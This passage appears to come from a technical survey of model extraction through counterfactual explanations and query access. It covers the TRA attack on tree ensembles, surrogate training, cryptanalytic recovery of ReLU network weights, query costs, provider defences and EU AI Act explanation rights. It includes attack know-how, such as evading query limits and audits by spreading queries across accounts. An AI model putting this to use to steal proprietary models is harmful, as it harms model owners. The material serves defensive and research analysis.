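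Here, doubling the number of tangents divides the error by about four. With more features, the error falls much more slowly, because its expected value for a large number *n* of random counterfactuals is of order *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)). The table shows how many times more counterfactuals the copier needs for a given improvement.

| Features | To halve the error | To reduce the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
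| 2 | 1.4 times as many | 3.2 times as many |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 11 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 21 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

The copy never becomes exact, because a polygon with finitely many sides cannot match a curve. The verifier cannot confirm the region exactly either, because some slightly different convex region would also fit any finite set of answers. There is therefore no finite certificate and no competitive ratio to calculate. A narrower class of regions can make an exact copy possible. If the copier knew that the region was a disc, two counterfactuals would usually be enough. The lines from the two query points through their counterfactuals meet at the centre, and the distance from there to either counterfactual is the radius.

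### Why the argument fails for trees

This theorem requires a convex approved region with a smooth boundary (one with a continuous second derivative), and tree models can break both conditions. The three-tree forest, for example, approves an L-shaped region. For the refused applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 14, the nearest counterfactual has a debt of 10, and the tangent there is the line where debt equals 10. A copier who approved only inputs below that line would refuse an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, whom the forest approves.

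Corners cause problems even when the approved region is convex. If a model approves only inputs with both features at most 0.4, the nearest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is the corner (0.4, 0.4). The line through that corner perpendicular to the segment between the two points is diagonal, but the model has no diagonal boundary.

In the same paper, Dissanayake and Dutta also give two results that do not need convexity. The first is for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. They divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One counterfactual per cell then gives the whole boundary. If the boundary crosses *k* cells, the probability that *n* random queries reach all of them is at least

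1 − *k*(1 − *v*)^*n*

Each cell contains the nearest counterfactuals for some share of the input space, and *v* is the smallest of these shares. With *k* = 100 and *v* = 0.001, about 7,600 queries give a probability of 95%. A copier cannot use this formula to plan an attack, because *k* and *v* depend on the unknown boundary. The assumption also fails in cells where two flat pieces meet.

The second result requires Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a model's output can change. Suppose the target and surrogate have the same output at every counterfactual, and neither output changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. If every point on the target's boundary is within 0.05 of a counterfactual, the two outputs differ by at most (2 + 2) · 0.05 = 0.2 along the boundary. The target's output there is 0.5, so the surrogate's is between 0.3 and 0.7. This limits the difference in probabilities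 but does not give the share of inputs with different labels. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, so it has no such limit.

### Counterfactual Clamping

Counterfactual Clamping, the attack in the same paper, trains a surrogate and does not rely on a convex boundary. It reduces the same bias as DualCF does, but also works with services that explain only refusals. Training penalizes the surrogate when its approval probability at a counterfactual is below about 0.5, but not when it is higher, because real counterfactuals may lie some distance inside the approved region.

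The main experiments used 400 queries per copy, and the figures are averages over 100 runs. The targets and surrogates were small neural networks of the same design, with layers of 20 and 10 units. HELOC is a data set on home-equity loans.

| Data set | Test data: CF | Test data: Clamping | Uniform inputs: CF | Uniform inputs: Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
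| Default Credit | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The gain depends on how close the counterfactuals are to the boundary. In another test on HELOC, the service used C-CHVAE, which searches for realistic counterfactuals and often returns points far inside the approved region. With 200 queries, Clamping raised fidelity on test data from 78% to 82% but lowered it on uniform inputs from 85% to 78%. These figures are not guarantees, and the theorems above do not establish how well a trained surrogate will do.

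### How outputs reveal the neurons of a ReLU network

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's output is a linear function of the input. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear and bends only where a neuron switches.

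A network with one input shows how a copier can use the bends. Suppose its output is

*f*(*x*) = 1 + 2 · max(*x* − 3, 0) + max(*x* − 6, 0)

1. The copier queries 0 and 1 and gets 1 both times, so the output is flat there. Queries at 9 and 10 give 16 and 19, so the output follows the line 3*x* − 11 there.
2. The two lines meet at *x* = 4. If there were only one bend, the output at 4 would be 1. It is 3, so there must be another bend.
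3. A query at 4.1 gives 3.2, so the line through this part is 2*x* − 5. It meets the other two lines at 3 and 6, and queries at those points confirm both bends.

The copier has found both neurons with eight queries. If it knows that the network has only two, the copy is exact. Unlike halving, this method calculates the position of each bend directly, so its accuracy is limited only by the accuracy of the outputs.

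With several inputs, the slope is a list called the gradient, with one number for each input. Crossing the boundary of a first-layer neuron changes the gradient by a multiple of that neuron's weights. For 3 · max(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1, 0), the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (3, −6), so the copier can tell that the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. The copier doesn't need to know how the factor of 3 is split between this neuron and the next layer, because every split gives the same outputs.

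The copier cannot tell from a bend alone on which side the neuron is active. Since max(*z*, 0) = *z* + max(−*z*, 0), neurons active on opposite sides can produce the same bend and differ only by a linear term. Attacks therefore have two stages for each layer. They first recover each neuron's *signature*, which is its weights up to a common factor, and then its *sign*, which determines the active side. Once the first layer is known, the copier can calculate the inputs to the second layer and repeat the procedure.

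The first stage is easier when a service returns the gradient as an explanation, as in Milli and colleagues (2019), because the copier does not have to measure slopes. For a linear model, a single gradient is the list of weights. For a ReLU network, the difference between the gradients on the two sides of a bend gives a signature.

Without access to gradients, the copier estimates each slope from two outputs, and rounding limits the precision. If the outputs are close to 1 and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, rounding can change the slope by about 2 · 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this error by using all of the network's outputs instead of one. When a single neuron switches, the gradients of all the outputs change by multiples of the same list of weights, so a network with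 ten outputs gives ten measurements of the neuron's signature from the same queries. The improvement was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision, it became hard to tell whether two query points lay on the same linear piece.

### Proved guarantees for networks

No finite set of outputs identifies every ReLU network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves this with three neurons that form a bump:

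max(*x* − *c* + *ε*, 0) − 2 · max(*x* − *c*, 0) + max(*x* − *c* − *ε*, 0)

This function is zero everywhere except within *ε* of *c*. However the copier places its queries, a narrow enough bump fits between them and changes none of the answers. If the target network always outputs zero, even a verifier who knows this cannot prove it with finitely many queries. Over the class of all ReLU networks, some targets therefore have no finite certificate, and the competitive ratio is undefined. Small boxes would pose the same difficulty for TRA, but its oracle can rule out counterfactuals across a whole region.

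A guarantee must therefore exclude some networks. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, proved that a copier can exactly recover a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time if its weights are in general position, meaning free of special coincidences. Milli and colleagues had needed the stronger assumption that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Daniely and Granot also cover many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer has fewer neurons than both the input and the second hidden layer.

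*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026), the most recent proof for deeper networks, covers a different kind of neuron, which raises its total to an even power of at least 4. The network's output must also be a convex function of the input. The algorithm recovers the weights approximately, with at least 99% probability. For a fixed number of layers, *L*, the number of queries is polynomial in the width, *r*, but the bound contains a factor of about *r* to the power *L*². For three layers of width 16, this factor alone is 16⁹, about 69 billion. The algorithm can turn its copy into a ReLU network with a small average error, but the guarantee does not cover targets that are ReLU networks.

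*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) comes closest to an optimality result. It gives an algorithm for learning a single ReLU, even when the target is only approximately a ReLU, and proves that no algorithm can use substantially fewer queries. The hard case is a ReLU with a high threshold, whose output is zero for most inputs. The result does not give a competitive ratio, because it compares the algorithm with the best any learner can do in the worst case, not with a verifier who knows the target.

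### Measured results with numerical outputs

Attacks on deeper ReLU networks have been tested mostly by experiment. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million numerical outputs in less than an hour. Their method for finding signs took exponential time, which limited it to about three layers. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for signs and applied it to eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but assumed the copier already had the signatures. Later tests showed the existing method for finding signatures failed beyond the third layer.

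Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, carried out both stages on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only queries and the network's design. The service had to accept any input and return the full output in 64-bit arithmetic. One target classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

| | Digits | Photographs |
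|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 300 million | about 930 million |
| Relevant weights recovered | 99.68% | 99.90% |
| Share of inputs that use only recovered weights | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| Largest relative error on about three quarters of inputs | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

The share of weights copied overstates how well the copying worked, because more than nine tenths of the weights in both networks belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to copy. The few missing weights in later layers affect about a quarter of all inputs.

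More queries do not always help. To measure a weight between two neurons, the copier needs a point where the later neuron switches while the earlier one is active. For some pairs, no such point exists, although both neurons are active together elsewhere. When the copier was given all preceding layers of the digit network, doubling the number of switching points raised the share of covered inputs only from 74.1% to 74.8%. With 16 neurons per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures, with low precision.

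### Measured results with labels

A copier who receives only labels cannot see bends in the output, but the decision boundary also bends where a neuron switches. The copier follows the boundary to such a bend and measures the boundary's direction on each side. Several bends from the same neuron determine that neuron's signature.

Carlini and colleagues published a version of this attack in 2025 and concluded that it takes polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that conclusion. It reports that trained networks contain neurons that are active for practically every input, and that making them switch can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. If the copier misses these neurons, the errors carry over into later layers even with perfect arithmetic.

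Recovering the signs was another obstacle. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the 2025 method did not recover all the signs in the deep layers of a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The paper's tests of signatures in fully connected networks therefore used the true weights of all preceding layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports that another method, which solves a system of equations for the signs, usually works only for the first hidden layer when the service returns labels.

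*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) shows how to get the signs from bends the copier has already measured. A neuron affects the direction of the decision boundary only on its active side. Across many bends, the angle between the boundary's direction and the neuron's weights therefore varies more on that side. With 50 bends per neuron, this method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, compared with 337 for the earlier method. The test supplied exact signatures and the weights of earlier layers.

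They then copied four trained networks from labels alone. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified either digits or pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data. The copier knew each network's design. The last column shows agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs.

| Target | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
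| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of the noise inputs. It did not establish functional equivalence, and agreement on noise may differ from agreement on pictures of digits or clothing.

The copier used almost all its queries to measure bends, about 265,000 per bend, because it had to search for the boundary along each of the 784 input pixels on both sides of the bend. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the 5.3 billion queries would have cost about $2.7 million, for a network with only about 13,500 parameters. The 300 million numerical outputs for the digit network of Liu and colleagues would have cost about $150,000.

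### Guarantees by model class

In the table, *d* is the number of features, *P* the number of cells in a tree model's grid and *s* its number of split levels. "Proved" means proved by a theorem under the stated assumptions, and "measured" means measured in experiments on particular networks.

| Target | Answers required | Guarantee | Queries | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, forests and boosted trees | Label and locally optimal counterfactual in a chosen box | Proved: exact | At most 2*P* − 1 | Up to (2*P* − 1)/(*s* + 1) for TRA |
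| Linear model, differentiable distance | Label and nearest counterfactual | Proved: exact | 1 | 1 for a random query point |
| Linear model, polyhedral distance | Label and nearest counterfactual | Proved: exact | *d* + 1, at worst 2*d* − 1 | (*d* + 1)/*d* for the sum of absolute changes, if one weight is largest and the first point is off the boundary |
| Linear model, labels only | Labels | Proved: weights within a factor of 1 + *ε* | Grows with log(1/*ε*) | None, no finite certificate |
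| Convex region with a smooth boundary | Nearest counterfactuals in straight-line distance | Proved: expected error of order *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)) | *n* | None, no finite certificate |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | Numerical outputs | Proved: exact in general position | Polynomial | Not known |
| Convex network with even powers | Numerical outputs | Proved: approximate weights with 99% probability | Polynomial for a fixed number of layers | Not known |
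| ReLU network, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | Numerical outputs in 64-bit arithmetic | Measured: small error on about three quarters of inputs | 300 to 930 million | Not known |
| ReLU network, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | Measured: 98.5% to 100% agreement on noise | 5.3 to 106 billion | Not known |

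## What a provider can change in the explanation service

TRA's guarantee depends on a service that searches any box the copier specifies, returns counterfactuals on the boundary, correctly reports when there are none, and keeps answering queries. A provider can change each of these features, but every change also affects honest users, who want to know what would get them a loan or whether a refusal was fair.

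### Less exact counterfactuals

Khouna and colleagues repeated their experiments with the simple oracle, which checks only training records and up to 1,000 random points in a box, in place of the exact one. For the COMPAS forests, TRA needed almost the same number of queries with either oracle:

| Trees in the forest | Queries with the exact oracle | Queries with the simple oracle |
|---|---|---|
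| 5 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 138.8 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 147.6 | 149.2 |
| 75 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 130.4 |

Every forest copy had a measured fidelity of 1.00. For single trees, unfinished copies were sometimes better with the simple oracle, probably because its counterfactuals were more varied. But the copies of some trees trained on the Adult data were not quite exact, because the oracle missed counterfactuals that existed.

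The COMPAS forests were an easy test because they have so few possible inputs that 1,000 random points will include nearly every input in all but the largest boxes. Adult has 41 features and far too many possible inputs for 1,000 points to cover its boxes this well.

The table counts calls to the oracle, but the oracle requests many labels from the model to answer one call. A copier who had to imitate the oracle would pay for those labels. Before reporting "none", the oracle checks 1,000 random points as well as the training records in the box. If each counterfactual changes one feature, the copy of a forest with 100 trees has about 66 finished boxes, so imitating the oracle would take about 66,000 labels for the random points alone, compared with 130 calls. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the labels would cost $33, while the calls would cost 7 cents if the service charged the same for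 a call as for a label.

The copier would still need few queries but could no longer prove the copy's fidelity, because testing random points can't rule out a counterfactual. The copier would also need the training records or similar ones. For COMPAS, requesting the label of every possible input would take fewer queries and would prove the copy's fidelity.

A provider could also return counterfactuals well beyond the boundary on purpose. This removes the assumption of local optimality, but a copier can restore it with labels. Take the target on the unit square that predicts B at the centre and A wherever *x*₂ ≤ 0.4. Suppose the service answers a query at (0.5, 0.5) with (0.3, 0.1):

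1. The copier moves *x*₁ back to 0.5 and requests the label. It is still A, so the change in *x*₁ was unnecessary.
2. The copier then searches between 0.1 and 0.5 on *x*₂ by repeated halving. To a precision of 0.00001, this takes 16 labels and finds the threshold at 0.4.

Each repair takes 17 labels, which adds about 1,100 labels to TRA's 129 queries for a copy with 65 boxes and 64 cuts. Khouna and colleagues point out that a copier could refine the answers of any counterfactual service in a similar way, but they did not test TRA on deliberately distorted answers.

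Attacks that train a surrogate may not need the repair, since CF and DualCF usually did better with DiCE's inexact counterfactuals. *SoK* reports that slightly altering a different kind of explanation, used for image classifiers, changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Applicants have more to lose from distant counterfactuals. The applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 14 (in thousands of dollars) needs to pay off 4, but would try to pay off 9 if the service suggested a debt of 5 instead of 10. Khouna and colleagues warn that distant counterfactuals can require much more effort from a credit applicant than necessary.

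### Refusing searches in a chosen region

Khouna and colleagues list region restrictions in their slides as one way to make counterfactuals safer, but they present no tests. TRA assumes that the copier can choose which box the service searches. If the service always searches the whole input space, TRA can't confirm its boxes one at a time.

Whether an exact copy remains possible depends on the distance measure. Suppose a model on the unit square has a single threshold, at *x*₁ = 0.4, and the service always returns the nearest counterfactual. If the service uses straight-line distance, each answer establishes the label inside a disc around the query. A disc on one side of the threshold touches it at only one point, so any finite number of discs leaves gaps beside the threshold. A small box with the other label could lie in one of these gaps, so no finite set of queries can certify that a copy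 is exact.

If distance is measured as the largest change in any single feature, each answer confirms a square instead. The nearest counterfactuals to (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.7) are each 0.4 away, and the two resulting squares cover everything to the left of the threshold. A third query at (1, 0.5) covers everything to the right. Except for which side includes the threshold, three queries are enough to prove the whole model, only one more than with chosen boxes. A provider that refuses region queries should therefore avoid this distance measure or return counterfactuals that are only locally optimal, which don't confirm these squares.

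Restricting the choice of region would not affect the surrogate attacks CF and DualCF, because they never choose one. The provider would prevent a copier from proving that its copy is exact, but the copy could still have high fidelity.

Some applicants need to limit the search. For example, someone who can't pay off any debt has no use for a counterfactual with a lower debt. The provider can let applicants keep a feature at its present value without revealing much about the model, because with two continuous features, a search with a fixed debt covers only a line, and no finite number of lines fills a square.

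Limits in one direction are riskier. Suppose applicants may specify that a feature can only rise or only fall. A copier could then certify the lender's three-tree forest with four invented applicants:

| Invented applicant | Limits on the search | Label | Region confirmed by "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| income 40, debt 20 | income can only rise | approve | income 40 or more |
| income just below 30, debt 5 | income can only fall | refuse | income below 30 |
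| income 30, debt 10 | income can only rise, debt can only fall | approve | income 30 or more, debt at most 10 |
| income just below 40, debt just above 10 | income can only fall, debt can only rise | refuse | income below 40, debt above 10 |

These regions cover the whole input space, so the certificate is as small as the one with freely chosen boxes. This works because the lender never refuses someone for having higher income or lower debt, a rule that many credit models probably follow.

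The provider could reject some of these requests with little downside. Two are for ways an approved applicant could be refused, and the last is for a way a refused applicant could get a loan with less income and more debt. But someone about to retire might honestly make the second request to find out whether lower debt would make up for lower income.

### Withholding the answer "none"

A provider could allow searches in a box but stop answering "none" when no counterfactual exists there. The proof of every finished box depends on that answer being truthful.

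Leaving the reply blank achieves nothing if the service finds every counterfactual that exists, because the copier can read a blank reply as "none". If the service instead returns a counterfactual from outside the box, the copier can still infer that none exists inside, since the service would have returned one from inside if it could. A blank reply is ambiguous only if the service also withholds some real counterfactuals.

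Random omissions give little protection. Suppose the service hides 10% of counterfactuals at random, and the copier accepts a box as finished only after four blank replies. The chance of wrongly accepting a box that still needs cutting is then 1 in 10,000. For the copy with 65 boxes, the attack takes about 330 queries instead of 129, with less than a 1% chance of any mistake. If the service always gave the same reply to a repeated query, the copier could move the query point slightly each time. The omissions would also leave one in ten applicants who could have got a loan without advice on their first request.

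Systematic omissions are more effective, because repeating the query doesn't reveal them. Khouna and colleagues considered using DiCE as the oracle for TRA, but DiCE often failed to return valid counterfactuals when they restricted the search to a box. A provider that runs DiCE may therefore already answer "none" in many cases where a counterfactual exists. Khouna and colleagues didn't measure how much worse these false answers would make the copies.

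A copier that learned nothing from blank replies could still produce a correct copy. On the unit square with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7, for example, TRA's copy was exact before the first "none". Blank replies would therefore keep an auditor from proving equivalence, but they would not stop a thief who only wants a working model.

### Query limits and auditing

The theorems assume that the copier can make as many queries as the attack needs. A provider can limit queries, but how well a limit works depends on the attack. Against the COMPAS forests, CF and DualCF had 3,000 queries each, while TRA never averaged more than 150. A limit of 1,000 would have cut CF and DualCF to a third of their queries and left TRA unaffected. *SoK* argues more generally that defences based on query volume become less convincing as attacks need fewer queries.

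The provider also has to decide who the limit applies to. With five explanations per account, a copier would need 26 accounts to copy a forest that takes 130 queries. Copying the average breast cancer forest would take at least 1,779 queries and 356 accounts. A bank customer that explains 500 refusals a day would need a daily limit of at least 500, and an employee could hide the 130-query attack in about a quarter of a day's traffic. Tight limits would also hinder consumer groups and researchers who compare many similar applicants to look for discrimination.

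A provider can estimate whether a query limit would help by running TRA on its own model and counting the queries. A limit below that count would stop this attack before it finishes, as long as the copier can't open more accounts. But the copy could already be exact or nearly exact by then. On the chessboard, for example, TRA had the right labels after half its queries.

Auditing looks for suspicious patterns instead of counting queries. TRA leaves an obvious pattern if the copier uses the default settings, because every query point is the centre of a box whose limits come from earlier replies. The copier can avoid the centres by querying realistic applicants, since the proof works for any point in the box. It is harder to hide that the limits come from earlier replies, but the copier could spread the boxes over several accounts or make them overlap.

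*SoK* classes the evidence for query limits and auditing as partial or indirect. It cites tests of Autolycus, in which query budgets slowed the attack. It also cites Aïvodji and colleagues, who noted that an attack with few counterfactual queries can resemble ordinary use, and that one person can pose as many customers. Khouna and colleagues only suggest both measures. In theory, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence that judges clients only by their queries can reliably stop the copying of decision trees without affecting honest clients.

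### Robust counterfactuals

A robust counterfactual lies some distance inside the region with the new label, which breaks the assumption that counterfactuals are on the boundary. Otto and colleagues showed that, for linear models with polyhedral distances, using robust counterfactuals at most doubles the number of calls if the copier knows the margin. They did not study trees, where a service that requires robustness can also answer "none" when a counterfactual exists.

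Suppose the lender returns only inputs that stay approved after any change of up to 1 in income or debt. It then tells the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 14 to reduce the debt to 9 instead of 10. If TRA cuts at 9, the strip between 9 and 10 falls in the upper box. The lender approves applicants with an income of 35 in that strip, but no input there is robust, because adding 1 to the debt would lead to refusal. The service can therefore report that it has no counterfactual, and TRA would wrongly label the strip "refuse".

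A copier who knows the margin can move the cut back to 10. But if the lender approves a region less than 2 wide, it contains no robust input, so the service never returns a point from it. Forests with continuous features may have many such narrow regions, because each tree places its thresholds slightly differently. Missing these regions would prevent an exact copy but might barely reduce fidelity. A copier could look for them with label queries, without a guarantee of finding them all.

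Robustness is the only one of these changes that applicants might ask for anyway. The applicant in the example has to pay off 5 instead of 4, but the loan no longer depends on hitting the threshold exactly.

### Privacy-preserving counterfactuals

Methods that protect the training data often use differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the output depends very little on any single record. *SoK* stresses that differential privacy does not keep the model itself secret. If a provider trains a decision tree with differential privacy and then answers queries exactly, TRA copies the tree as easily as any other.

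Adding the randomness while generating the counterfactuals is more promising, because the returned points may then lie off the boundary. *SoK* reports that Ezzeddine and colleagues (2024) did this for neural networks. Their private counterfactuals reduced the agreement between copy and target to nearly the level the attack reached without counterfactuals, while keeping some of their value as advice.

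These results come from an attack that trains a surrogate. The effect on TRA might be much smaller, because a copier using TRA could check each returned point with a label query and move it to the boundary, as with any inexact counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues leave this question to future work and suggest studying, for example, the privacy-preserving counterfactuals of Vo and colleagues (2023). Until someone tests these against TRA, there is no evidence that they prevent exact reconstruction.

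A provider can also return only one counterfactual per query. This would weaken the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, who found that several diverse counterfactuals per query improve surrogates, but TRA needs only one. With only one counterfactual, applicants would lose the choice between, for example, earning more and paying off debt.

### What the law requires

Khouna and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as a reason providers explain their models. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (organisations that use the systems, such as banks) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions for use.

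According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 does not apply to the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the annex.

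| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 |

Neither article requires counterfactuals, nor does either require a service that searches a chosen box.

An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set the dates for Article 13. It did not postpone Article 86, which follows the AI Act's general application date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date is unchanged.

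It is unclear how much effect Article 86 has before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from then. For most high-risk systems already in use by that date, the amended Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this could exclude an older credit model from Article 86 for as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

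Other EU law already requires explanations. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An algorithm had judged a woman financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used. The risk of copying therefore does not in general justify refusing to give any explanation.

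BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to help people recognise violations of their rights and decide whether to complain. It asks for guidelines linking the right to an explanation with the right to complain. To meet this standard, an explanation would have to cover the data used and how they led to the result. A counterfactual alone may not do this.

Article 86 also protects only people who are subject to a decision, so a deployer can refuse to explain decisions about invented applicants. Outsiders could then no longer choose their query points freely, and TRA would lack queries in many boxes, especially those with unrealistic combinations of features. However, applicants could no longer try out a change before making it. A deployer could also still copy the provider's model by submitting invented applicants itself.

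### Reasons instead of counterfactuals

A provider could replace counterfactuals with reasons, such as "refused because income is below 40 and debt is above 10". This reason applies to everyone in the box it describes, so it gives a copier the same information as the answer "none" for that box.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called Faithful Defense. For logical models, it chooses explanations that are completely true but reveal as little as possible about the decision boundary. For example, a lender could validly refuse an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 14 either because the income is below 30, or because the income is below 40 and the debt is above 10. If the lender has already given the second reason to someone else, a copier learns nothing new about the boundary when the lender repeats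 it.

This can slow down a copier who sees only a few explanations, but it can't stop one who may invent applicants from making an exact copy. The copier always asks about an applicant whom no earlier reason covers, so each answer confirms a new region. The attack ends when the reasons cover the whole input space, and it takes at most as many queries as the provider has different reasons. If the lender with the three-tree forest always gives the broadest reasons available, four queries are enough. That is the offline optimum, so the competitive ratio for this lender is 1.

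Narrower reasons would make the attack longer. The lender could say that it refuses applicants with incomes between 19 and 21 and debts between 13 and 15, which is true but covers little of the space. The applicant would also learn almost nothing about what would have to change.
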